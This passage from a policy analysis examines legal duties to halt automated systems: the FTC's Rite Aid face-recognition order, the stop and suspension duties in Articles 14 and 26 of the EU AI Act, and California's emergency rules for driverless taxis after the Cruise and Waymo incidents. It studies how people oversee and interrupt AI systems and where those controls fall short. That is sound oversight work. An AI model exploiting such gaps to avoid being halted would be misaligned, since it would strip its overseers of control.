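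In 2020, Rite Aid had no record of its face recognition system's error rate, so nothing prompted it to stop using the system. Under the order's evidence requirement, a lack of evidence that the system works is itself a reason to stop, and the FTC does not have to show that anyone was harmed.

The remaining provisions make it easier to find out whether the company is complying.

| Provision | What Rite Aid must do | Who can check |
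|---|---|---|
| III, monitoring | Name a qualified employee to run the programme; assess risks and test each system before use and every year; report to the board | FTC, from written records |
| IV, notice and complaints | Tell people when it adds them to a watchlist or acts against them, with exceptions for safety; investigate complaints and reply | The people affected |
| V, retention | Set a time limit for keeping each type of data, normally no more than five years | FTC, from the written schedule |
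| VI, disclosure | Post clear notices in stores and online wherever it uses such a system | Anyone |
| VII–X, data security | Make no false claims about data protection; run a security programme and have an outside assessor review it every two years | The assessor and the FTC |
| XI, certification | Have the chief executive or another senior manager certify compliance every year | FTC |
| XII–XVI, reporting | Report data breaches; give managers a copy of the order; file a sworn compliance report after a year; keep records; answer FTC requests within 14 days | FTC, which may interview staff and pose as a customer |

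The outside assessor reviews only data security. Rite Aid itself arranges the accuracy tests that would trigger its duty to discontinue the system, although qualified people must carry them out objectively.

### Why the order works without a stop function

The order regulates Rite Aid's use of a system, so it applies whether or not the software has a stop button. The company can comply by switching off the cameras' matching function or ending a vendor's contract, and it can tell staff to ignore alerts in the meantime. A vendor that runs the software on its own servers does not have to shut them down.

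The order also passes the five-part test for an enforceable duty. It names Rite Aid and its subsidiaries, and it prohibits a specific act. The company showed in July 2020 that it could stop using face recognition within days. Outsiders can look for a breach, as Reuters did by visiting 75 stores, though seeing a camera proves little because ordinary cameras remain legal. FTC staff can also question employees, who would receive the system's alerts. For sanctions, the federal court kept the power to enforce the settlement, and lying in a sworn statement is a crime.

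A duty to discontinue a system suits systems that cause harm slowly. Switching off face recognition within a week would have spared many customers at almost any point in those eight years. A one-week deadline would not have helped at Knight, where the damage was done within an hour. The duty can keep a fast system from running again after an accident, but an automatic limit is still needed to contain the damage during one.

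### Weak points

It is much harder to check that a company has deleted its pictures and models than that it has stopped using them. Customers and employees can notice signs of a forbidden system in a store, but not a copy of a model on a private server. The FTC can demand records and question staff, but it depends heavily on the company's sworn statement. Rite Aid only has to ask other companies that received the pictures to confirm deletion, and pass on any replies. The matching software may also remain in use, because a vendor that trained it on pictures from other sources can keep selling it to other shops.

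The order also came more than three years after Rite Aid switched the system off, so its purpose was to prevent the company from using it again rather than to end ongoing harm. The FTC argued that this was necessary because Rite Aid still had the means and incentive to restart. The order provided no money for customers whom staff had wrongly accused.

Rite Aid's record under an earlier order gives some reason to doubt how closely it would have followed this one. Since 2010, an FTC order had required Rite Aid to protect customers' personal data and have outside assessors review its safeguards every two years. The FTC alleged that the company had been violating that order since at least 2017. Assessors told Rite Aid in January 2020 that it was not consistently rechecking its vendors' data security. The company did not fix the problem, and assessors reported it again in January 2022. The FTC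 did not sue until December 2023.

The order binds only Rite Aid. Its former vendors can supply other retailers, which do not have the duties in the order unless a general rule imposes them. Extending the remedy case by case depends on the FTC's willingness to investigate and sue. All three commissioners voted to bring this case, but the settlement does not commit their successors to bring another.

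### After the stores closed

Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy when it signed the settlement, and it filed again in May 2025. The chain had 2,284 stores when it first filed and about 1,245 at the second filing, according to Fox Business' *Rite Aid closes down all remaining stores after bankruptcy*. *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business* (Bacon, 2025) reports that the last 89 closed in October 2025.

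The order runs until at least March 2044 and has no clause releasing the company when it stops trading, so the closures did not end it. But a ban on face recognition in shops has no practical effect on a company without shops, and a fine would do little to deter one that is giving its remaining assets to creditors. The settlement explicitly allowed Rite Aid to distribute everything it owned. By November 2025 it had sold most of its assets, and landlords, insurers and pension funds were contesting its liquidation plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rite Aid Bankruptcy Plan Opposed by Landlords, Pensions, Insurer* (2025).

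The order also covers Rite Aid's "successors and assigns", which could matter for the stores Rite Aid sold. CVS took over 63 former Rite Aid stores in Idaho, Oregon and Washington, and prescription files from 626 pharmacies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Buying a company's premises or customer files does not automatically make the buyer its legal successor. If CVS is not a successor, it could install face recognition in those 63 stores without breaching the order.

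## The EU AI Act's stop function and duty to suspend use

The FTC's order against Rite Aid binds one company, but the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will place similar duties on every organisation that sells or uses a "high-risk" AI system in the EU. A provider must design such a system so that a person can interrupt it, and a deployer that sees certain risks must suspend use of the system. Neither duty applies before December 2027, and no court or regulator has enforced them, so their meaning still depends on the Act's wording.

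*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes two ways an AI system can be high-risk under the Act. The system may be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one. Alternatively, its provider may intend it for one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, such as education, recruitment and the administration of justice. Article 14 does not require a stop function for a system outside both groups, however much harm it could do.

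The Act does not cover military and national security uses, or laboratory testing before a system goes on the market. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and some other products because they have their own EU safety rules. These exemptions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

### The stop function in Article 14

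*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's copy of the text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse any output. They must also be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

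Reversing an output and interrupting the system are separate powers. If a recruiter overrules one rejection, the software can still reject the next applicant for the same bad reason unless someone interrupts it.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies everything on that list, including the stop. A provider could argue that a system that only makes suggestions needs no stop button, because staff can ignore the suggestions. The provider decides this when it designs the system, and an authority may disagree later.

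Article 14(3) lets the provider ensure oversight in either or both of two ways. It can build a measure into the system "when technically feasible", or it can identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as cancelling the system's passwords. The feasibility condition applies only to built-in measures. The basic duty to make oversight effective has no feasibility exception, so a provider that cannot build in a stop must still find the deployer another way to oversee the system.

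On this reading, a provider may not sell a system for high-risk use if nobody can halt it by any means, unless the provider can show that a stop would be inappropriate or disproportionate. A provider might argue for a looser reading, and no court has settled the point.

Article 14 also leaves open whether feasibility depends on the system as built or on what the provider could have built. Under the first reading, a provider could excuse itself through its own design choices. The second reading fits the text better, because the provider must identify oversight measures before the system goes on the market, when it can still change the design.

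artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, part of the Act's introductory explanation, describes a stronger form of control. Where appropriate, a high-risk system should have built-in limits that it cannot override, and it should respond to its human operator. It should also help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but create no duties of their own.

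A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) advises that every high-risk system have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, whatever its level of autonomy. One of the guide's examples is a system that proposes insulin doses. Switching it off at once is safe only if a doctor can take over the dosing, so the deployer also needs a plan for continuing the work without it.

### The duty to suspend use in Article 26

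Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and support them in the role. A junior employee who needs permission from three managers to switch a system off arguably lacks the required authority.

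A deployer must suspend use when it has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This duty applies even before there is proof or an injury. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor "without undue delay", along with the national market surveillance authority, which checks that products meet EU rules. The clause on suspension sets no deadline of its own.

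If a serious incident has already happened, the deployer must report it immediately, first to the provider. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a recruitment system can qualify.

The duty to suspend use resembles the discontinuation duty in Rite Aid's order, since a deployer can stop using a system even if it has no stop function. But Rite Aid must stop if it lacks evidence that a system is accurate, whereas an Article 26 deployer must stop only if it has some reason to think there is a risk. Rite Aid kept no records of most of its alerts, and a company that did the same might claim that it had no such reason. The duty to monitor weakens that excuse, because failing to monitor is itself a breach.

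Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules of EU financial law. This exception mentions only monitoring, so they presumably still have to suspend a system when they see a risk.

### From a breach to a recall or a fine

The provider's documents can reveal a missing stop function before the system harms anyone. The provider must write technical documentation that shows authorities how the system meets the Act's requirements. AESIA's list of suggested documents includes a manual that explains how the deployer can interrupt the system. The provider must also give deployers complete, correct and clear instructions for use, under the text in RGPD's *Article 13*. If none of these documents explains how to halt the system, an inspector has good reason to ask whether it can be halted.

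Once a high-risk system is on the market, responsibility for acting on a defect passes between several parties.

| Stage | Who acts | What they must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension (Article 26) | Deployer | Suspend use; inform the provider or distributor and the authority | Notice "without undue delay"; none stated for suspension |
| Correction (Article 20) | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system; inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers | Immediately |
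| Evaluation (Article 79) | National authority | Check whether the system complies with the Act | None stated |
| Order to correct (Article 79) | Provider or another responsible company | Bring the system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it | 15 working days at most |
| Provisional measures (Article 79) | National authority | Ban or restrict the system on its market, withdraw it or recall it | After the company fails to correct it in time |

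Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider must act as soon as it has reason to consider that its system breaks the Act, without waiting for an order. If the system also presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it, and inform the authorities.

The difference between withdrawal and recall matters most for existing customers. Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act defines withdrawal as preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use for deployers that already have it. A provider that only withdraws a rented service stops signing up new customers, but current ones may keep using it. An authority would have to require a recall to halt the service everywhere, and the provider could carry that out from its own servers.

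Article 79 of the EU AI Act gives the company at most 15 working days to comply after an evaluation that has no time limit. Once an authority imposes a provisional measure, other member states and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act bans. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified.

This procedure is far too slow to halt a system that causes its damage in minutes, as Knight's did. A system that harms people gradually could also keep harming them for weeks while the authority and the provider correspond. The deployer's duty to suspend use applies during that period, but only if the deployer has noticed the risk.

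artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* caps fines at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million. Deployers are liable for breaches of Article 26 and providers for breaches of Article 16, which lists providers' duties, including compliance with Article 14 and corrective action under Article 20.

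### A CV-screening service with no halt function

Suppose that in January 2028 a retailer starts renting a newly launched service that screens job applications. The service runs on the provider's servers, collects applications from the retailer's careers page, scores them and emails a rejection to everyone below a set score. Recruiters can see the scores but have no control for pausing the service. In March a recruiter notices that the service has rejected almost every applicant with a long gap in employment, most of them mothers returning to work.

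The provider can comply with Article 14 without a stop button if it has given the retailer a "similar procedure". The instructions might explain how to disconnect the careers page and block outgoing emails. The procedure would have to leave the work in a safe state, which here would mean that no queued rejections go out and no applications are lost.

If the system has no stop button and no procedure for stopping it, the provider is very probably in breach. It could hardly claim that a pause was technically infeasible, since software companies routinely suspend customers' accounts. It could more plausibly argue that a stop was disproportionate because recruiters could reverse any rejection, but that argument is weak for a service that emails applicants before a recruiter has looked at their applications.

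The provider must also correct the service once the retailer reports the recruiter's discovery. If the same fault affects other customers, the provider must correct it for them too, because Article 79 requires a company to correct every affected system it has made available in the EU.

As the employer, the retailer must appoint someone competent to oversee the service and give that person the authority to suspend it. It must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk AI system to help make decisions about them. If current employees also apply through the service, the retailer must inform them and their representatives before using it. It must also monitor the results, which here would mean comparing rejection rates across groups of applicants.

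After the discovery in March, the retailer has reason to see a risk of discrimination and must suspend use. It can do so without the provider's help:

- Disconnect the careers page so that no new applications reach the service.
- Cancel the keys that let the service read the applicant database or send email from the retailer's account.
- Tell recruiters to ignore existing scores and read the applications themselves.
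- Preserve the logs, and notify the provider and the national authority.

Suspension means that the retailer no longer relies on the service, even if the software is still running. The service may continue running for other customers and may finish scoring applications it has already received. If it sends emails from the provider's own account, the retailer may be unable to block the last rejections. Article 26 does not require the retailer to reconsider people the service has already rejected, though discrimination law may.

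Who is in breach therefore depends on what each company did.

| What happened | Provider | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions contain a working halt procedure, and the employer uses it promptly | Meets the stop requirement | Meets the duty to suspend |
| There is no way to halt the service, but the employer cuts its access | Probably breaches Article 14 | Meets the duty to suspend |
| There is no way to halt the service, and the employer keeps using it after March | Probably breaches Article 14 | Breaches Article 26 |
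| The procedure works, but the overseer has no authority to use it | Meets the stop requirement | Breaches Article 26 |
| The employer never checks the results, so it notices nothing | Depends on the service's design | Breaches the monitoring duty |

The provider's failure does not excuse the employer, because the employer can stop using the service by other means. Separating the two parties' duties is the main strength of the Act's design. The duty to suspend meets most of the five-part test for an enforceable duty, since it names the deployer, requires a specific act within the deployer's control and carries a fine. Its weak point is that breaches are hard to observe. A rejected applicant cannot tell whether the retailer's recruiters saw a warning in March, so an authority would have to learn of it from logs, an employee or the provider.

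### Who may order a halt, and when use may resume

Perez argues that stop requirements such as Article 14 leave the hardest questions unsettled, including who may stop the system, when, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. None of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed fully specifies how to coordinate a halt, what to preserve or when use may resume.

The criticism is strongest when Article 14 is read alone. Article 26 partly answers it by requiring the deployer to appoint an overseer with authority and to suspend use when it has reason to see a risk. But Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff. The retailer could let any recruiter suspend the service, or reserve the decision for a director who meets the team once a month. A regulator could argue that the second arrangement leaves the overseer without real authority, but the Act sets no clear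 limit.

A flexible trigger also has advantages, because an error rate that suits CV screening could be far too high for insulin dosing, and a single fixed rate would probably suit neither. The drawback is that a hesitant manager can always ask for more evidence. The retailer could reduce this problem by setting its own trigger in advance, such as a particular gap in rejection rates between men and women.

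The Act does contain one precise stop rule, for police who use face recognition on recorded images to search for a suspect. They generally need authorisation from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to judicial review, and they must request it within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop that use "with immediate effect" and delete the linked personal data. The rule specifies who decides, what triggers the stop and how quickly it must happen. It shows that lawmakers can write such a rule for a narrow use, but most high-risk systems involve no comparable request that an authority could refuse.

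The largest gap is that Article 26 does not say what evidence is needed to restart a suspended system or who must approve the restart. If an authority ordered a correction, the company can show that the system complies again. If the retailer suspended the service on its own initiative, it could accept the provider's assurance that the fault is gone and switch the service back on the next day. If the fault remained, the retailer would again have reason to see a risk, but more applicants might lose a chance at a job before anyone noticed.

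National law can fill some of these gaps. The Act allows member states to adopt rules that protect workers better and to encourage collective agreements that do the same. A trade union could negotiate an agreement that names a person with the power to halt an employer's system and sets conditions for restarting it.

### Agents that run without close supervision

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act suits conventional AI better than agents. Its drafters treated an AI system as something with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, made and used by companies in distinct roles. But an agent may choose new tools and pass work to other services while it works. It may also be rented by a company that knows little about its model, for a task that the model's maker knows little about.

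An experiment by the AI company Anthropic illustrates why it can be hard to know when to stop an AI system. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for a month. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts when employees asked for them. It also proposed to deliver products in person. The financial loss was trivial, and a vending machine is not a high-risk system. But the problem built up over many decisions, so an overseer looking for one clearly wrong output might not have known when to intervene.

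A defender of the Act can reply that oversight must match the system's level of autonomy. A provider that sells a recruitment agent has to add stronger controls, such as a spending limit or a block on sending emails without approval, than it would for a simple scoring tool. AESIA generally recommends that a person validate each action in high-risk uses, and discourages reviewing actions only afterwards.

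Requiring approval for every action would remove much of the reason for using an agent, and the Bank of England's deputy governor has called it unrealistic in finance. The disagreement is therefore about whether companies should use highly independent agents for high-risk work at all. On the stricter reading of Article 14, a provider may not sell an agent for that work if nobody can effectively oversee it, which would make the Act restrictive but not unsuitable.

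The more serious problem is that Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many fall outside that category because their providers do not intend them for use in an area the Act lists as high-risk. For example, an agent that manages a company's files can delete them without any breach of Article 14.

Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that providers of models with "systemic risk" must identify and reduce that risk, and that a voluntary code of practice describes how. Article 14 does not apply to the model itself. If another company builds a CV-screening service on the model, that company is the provider of the high-risk system and must give its customers the stop function. It may need information from the model's maker to do so.

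### Overseers who defer to the machine

A stop function is useful only if the overseer recognises an error. Article 14 requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Awareness may not be enough, because a recruiter with 500 applications has little time to question the scores, and the scoring service saves the employer money only if recruiters accept most of the scores.

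The Rite Aid case suggests how far people can defer to a system. The FTC alleged that staff called the police even over a match between people of different races. Those employees had little training, so the case does not show how well-prepared overseers would behave. Ben Green gives a broader reason to doubt human oversight, concluding that people cannot perform the checks in oversight policies. People can also dismiss a machine too quickly, as Citigroup's trader did when he overrode hundreds of warnings.

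For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law may waive this for police, border and asylum authorities where it considers the requirement disproportionate. The second confirmation adds scrutiny only if both people examine the evidence independently instead of trusting the system's high score.

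AESIA proposes measuring deference with a "forced error" mode, which the provider builds in to produce wrong results during testing. The deployer then records whether its staff notice them. The retailer could plant 20 unjustified rejections among a batch of test applications. If recruiters caught only five, the retailer would know that their review was a poor safeguard, and it could reduce their workload or stop the service from sending rejections automatically.

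The guide limits this mode to test environments because a planted error in live use could harm a real applicant. Staff who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual, so a good result would be less informative than a bad one. Even so, testing the overseers before launch gives the employer a chance to fix the arrangement before an error is missed and a recruiter is blamed.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

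The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for the areas listed in Annex III. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as CV screening, and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety law. The same dates apply to Articles 20 and 26.

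The enforcement procedure in Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. An authority can therefore evaluate a CV-screening service today, but it cannot treat a missing stop function as a breach of Article 14 until December 2027. Until then, an employer that sees the service discriminating has no duty under Article 26 to suspend its use, though other laws may require the employer to act.

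The Omnibus also softened a general duty on staff knowledge. Companies previously had to ensure that employees who worked with AI understood it sufficiently, but now they have to take measures that support such understanding. Article 26 retains the stricter requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent and trained, but this requirement also does not apply until the new dates.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that the late standards, along with slow preparations by national governments, had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The relevant draft standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and was still in development when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025. AESIA offered the guide to help until approved standards are available, and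 planned to update it after the Omnibus.

An approved standard could specify details that Article 14 omits, such as how quickly a system must halt or how a provider should test that it halts in a safe state. A provider that follows such a standard can generally presume that it meets the part of the Act that the standard covers. Without a standard, each provider has to choose its own test and defend that choice if an authority disagrees.

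## Stopping driverless taxis in California

The EU AI Act does not define "safe state", and two failures of driverless taxis in San Francisco show why a definition is hard to write. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian and stopped. It should have stayed where it was, but it tried to pull over and dragged her along the road. In December 2025 cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in traffic during a power cut and blocked the streets when they should have moved.

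### Cruise in October 2023

On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman near Fifth and Market streets and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped with her trapped underneath. Fortune (2024) reports that the software misclassified the crash as a side impact and began pulling over to get the car out of traffic. The car dragged her 20 feet, severely injuring her. A car covers that distance in seconds, so a remote worker would have had almost no time to intervene.

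Cruise briefed regulators and city officials the next day. It later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed those briefings by interviewing 88 employees and contractors and reading more than 200,000 documents. According to a summary Cruise published, staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but did not mention the dragging aloud. In early communications with some regulators, the company said only that the car had stopped after hitting her. An official who could not see the video properly could therefore have believed the car had stopped safely.

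Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators in the briefings. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. He also notes that Cruise did mention the dragging in a later written report to the federal road safety regulator.

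California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. One of its stated reasons was a failure to disclose information, according to a company statement carried in TipRanks' *GM's Cruise accepts Quinn Emanuel's conclusions on October 2 incident*. The suspension made it illegal to run the cars without drivers, but the DMV could not halt them itself and relied on Cruise to take them off the road. Cruise then paused its driverless taxi services in all its markets, including those outside California, and its chief executive resigned, Michigan Public (2024) reports.

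Like the discontinuation duty in Rite Aid's order, a permit suspension can work even if the system has no stop function. It worked at Cruise because one company controlled the whole fleet and had a business to lose. But the suspension came 22 days after the crash, and until then other Cruise cars could have made the same mistake. The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* (2024) concludes from the Quinn Emanuel report that the company did not consider the dragging serious enough to fix the cars.

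### The power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to as many as 130,000 customers in San Francisco. The outage began at about 1:09 p.m., according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco*, and traffic lights went dark at major junctions. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Associated Press' *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that some stopped inside junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them.

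Waymo had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Axios and the Associated Press say only that "many" of them stalled, so the exact number is uncertain. Waymo suspended the service on Saturday evening, hours after the power failed. It resumed the following afternoon, according to *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (Friedman, 2025). These times do not show how long any one car blocked a road.

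Waymo programs its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic signals as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday and that these requests spiked. Remote staff fell behind, and some cars waited in traffic for an answer.

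Two other problems could have made clearing the streets harder. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, a failure that Axios links to the danger of cars losing contact with remote staff. Smith observed in a post for Stanford CIS, the university's internet law centre, that some stopped taxis were blocking others. Staff might have to move one car before they could free the next, which is difficult if the remote system treats each car separately.

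Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). It also announced a software update to help the cars cross junctions "more decisively" when the traffic lights are out, better emergency procedures, and new training material for first responders. If the update reduces requests for confirmation, it should shorten the queue, but it would also remove some human checks at junctions where other drivers may be behaving unpredictably.

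Waymo could stop its cars but could not get enough of them moving again. Testing only the stop function would not reveal this missing capability. A company could pass a test by stopping and restarting one car, yet run out of staff when hundreds of cars needed help at once.

### Why neither stopping nor moving is always safe

Under California law, a driverless car that cannot continue should reach a "minimal risk condition", which the state DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. That definition leaves out other harms. For example, a car stopped across a fire station's doors may be unlikely to crash but still delay an ambulance or fire engine.

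The right action depends on what surrounds the car, and sometimes on what is under it.

| Situation | If the car stays where it is | If the car moves |
|---|---|---|
| A person is trapped underneath | Rescuers can reach the person | It may drag the person |
| The traffic lights are dark and remote staff do not answer | It blocks the junction | It may collide with crossing traffic |
| A fire engine needs the lane | It delays the crew | It clears the way, if it has somewhere to go |
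| A fire is spreading towards the road | It endangers any passengers | It may get them out, or meet other blocked cars |

A rule to stop immediately would have helped the woman under the Cruise car, and a rule to leave the traffic lane after every collision would have helped the crews trying to clear San Francisco's junctions, but neither rule would have helped both. Because the better choice can change within seconds, the car's software often has to decide, and Cruise's software chose wrongly because it had misclassified the collision.

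The DMV's 2026 rules require companies to provide for both keeping a car in place and moving it. Remote staff must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. They must also be able to immobilise it, let an emergency official move it if it has an override system, or make it move as the official directs. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company that wants to carry paying passengers must separately explain how a failing car will stop safely, including by moving out of active lanes where practicable. The rules do not specify how the software should choose between staying and moving, but they give emergency officials a way to correct the choice once they are in contact with the company.

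### Assembly Bill 1777 and the 2026 rules

Before the power cut, California had passed a law on directing driverless cars in emergencies, but it was not yet in force. Assembly Bill 1777 became law on 27 September 2024 (LegiScan, *AB 1777*, 2024). Its emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026 (text on FindLaw), just over six months after Waymo's cars stalled. The DMV adopted detailed regulations to go with them on 28 April 2026.

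The main new power is the emergency geofencing message, which directs driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. An official can identify the area by street address, junction or map coordinates, and must set an initial duration, which officials can extend. The table shows this power and the other provisions that began on 1 July.

| Provision | Who may use it | What the company must do | Time limit |
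|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency geofencing message | Dispatchers, police and other first responders | Direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area | 2 minutes |
| Emergency telephone line | The same officials | Answer through a remote worker who knows the cars' situation | 30 seconds |
| Voice link on the car | Officials near the car | Connect them to such a worker | 30 seconds |
| Remote intervention | Remote staff, working with an official | Have the ability to immobilise the car, move it as directed or let the official move it | None stated |
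| Manual override, if the car has one | Police and firefighters | Give them access and training | None stated |
| Notice of noncompliance | Police | Send the notice or related information to the DMV | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it for priority review |

The law does not require every car to have a manual override. If a car lacks one, emergency crews have to rely on the remote staff or tow it. Each company must publish a plan with instructions for emergency crews on how to approach its cars, cut the electrical power and remove a car from the road. Commercial vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more are generally exempt from the requirements for a voice link and override access, but not from those for the telephone line and geofencing.

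When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, police have no driver to ticket, but an officer who sees the offence can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which passes it to the DMV. The rule on notices sets no fine. The Office of Assemblymember Ting (2024), who wrote the bill, said data from the notices would help the DMV track safety and adjust permits when necessary.

### How the geofencing duty became narrower

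The California DMV's first draft, *Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2025), proposed a stronger geofence than the final rule. It prohibited driverless cars from operating in an avoidance area until the agency that had issued the message authorised travel to resume. The final rule instead requires the manufacturer to "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area for the time the official has set.

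The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the DMV changed the draft because it agreed with commenters that the text went further than Assembly Bill 1777, which requires only that the company issue the direction.

The difference matters when a car does not respond. Suppose a fire captain orders driverless cars out of four blocks around a burning building. The company sends the instruction after 90 seconds, but three stalled cars remain in front of a hydrant. Under the draft, those cars would have been operating in a prohibited area, though the company could have argued that a stalled car was not operating. Under the final wording, the company appears to have met the two-minute deadline even though the cars are still there. The captain can use the telephone line to have them moved, but no deadline applies to moving them.

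The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes the rule more strictly than the legal text does. It states that cars already in the area must exit, that no others may enter, and that violations may lead to restriction or suspension of a permit. A company defending itself at a hearing would probably point to the narrower legal text. The DMV could reply that it may also act against a fleet that poses an unreasonable risk, even if the company sent its instruction on time.

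### The five-part test

The new rules meet most of the test for an enforceable duty. They place the duty on the manufacturer that holds the permit, and they require specific acts within time limits that a court or regulator can check. The law also sets out who has the authority to stop the system, which Article 26 of the EU AI Act leaves to each deployer. A police officer or dispatcher can send a geofencing message without the company's agreement that there is an emergency. A bystander cannot send one but can call the emergency services, and the dispatcher can then contact the company.

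Feasibility is the weaker part. A company can normally send one instruction to its whole fleet within two minutes, but a car with a failed sensor or no clear path may be unable to follow it. Agencies also have to prepare in advance. After an official gives notice that they want to use geofencing messages, the company has 30 business days, about six weeks, to supply the information needed to start. A fire department that first asks during an earthquake may therefore be unable to send the messages in time.

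An official can easily observe some breaches, such as a telephone call that nobody answers within 30 seconds. But the time a company sent an instruction to its fleet is in the company's own records, so the DMV may have to ask for it. It can do this with a preliminary information notice, another enforcement tool described in Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV can suspend the company's permit if it does not respond.

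The testing rules also require monthly reports on cars that stop in a traffic lane and cannot continue. Companies testing driverless cars must record how long each car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether others from the same fleet were stuck within 50 metres of it. This duty begins 120 days after the rules take effect, which is about the end of August 2026 if counted from their adoption.

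Such reports would have made the December stoppage easier to measure, but they might have left out part of it. The definition covers a car that someone has to retrieve or drive away. A car that waited ten minutes for a remote worker's answer and then drove on by itself may not count, although it would have blocked the road for those ten minutes.

### Penalties and the return to service

The DMV enforces its rules mainly through a company's permit. It can suspend or revoke the permit, and it can now also restrict the company to fewer cars, a smaller area or shorter hours, or require a human in the car. These partial measures make enforcement more credible, because a regulator may hesitate to remove a whole fleet over one unanswered call. The geofencing and telephone provisions do not set a fine for each breach, so a company may face no immediate penalty for a minor one.

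The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before suspending a permit for commercial service, and 15 days for a testing permit. If the company requests a hearing in time, the DMV must postpone a commercial suspension that is due to start before it has decided the case. It can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", which means a substantial likelihood that someone will be severely injured, or that a severe injury will be made worse, before an investigation can finish. It can also suspend a commercial permit immediately if the company has misrepresented safety information. The DMV needs this second power because it cannot judge a hazard from an incomplete account, as the Cruise crash showed.

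California's rules are more detailed than the EU AI Act about when a suspended system may return. A company with a suspended commercial permit must describe how it has addressed the deficiencies, and the DMV lifts the suspension once it is satisfied. Under Assembly Bill 1777, the DMV also may not reinstate a permit unless the manufacturer certifies that it meets the requirements for emergency contact and remote intervention. But the rules do not specify what evidence should satisfy the DMV, such as a repeat of the failed manoeuvre on a test track. For a suspended testing permit, the reinstatement clause mentions only the company's description.

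The final rule dropped the requirement for authorisation, so cars may return to a geofenced area when the set time runs out, unless an official has extended it. An incident commander who is busy with a fire could forget to extend it, and the fleet could then lawfully drive back in.

### When the connection fails

Every remote power in the Californian rules depends on a connection between the company and its cars. The rules require a backup communications network and continuous monitoring of each car. The company must also describe what its cars can do if the connection fails or degrades, and how it will deal with a car that has stopped as a result. The rules do not require a car that has lost contact to clear the lane, nor do they limit how long it may stay there.

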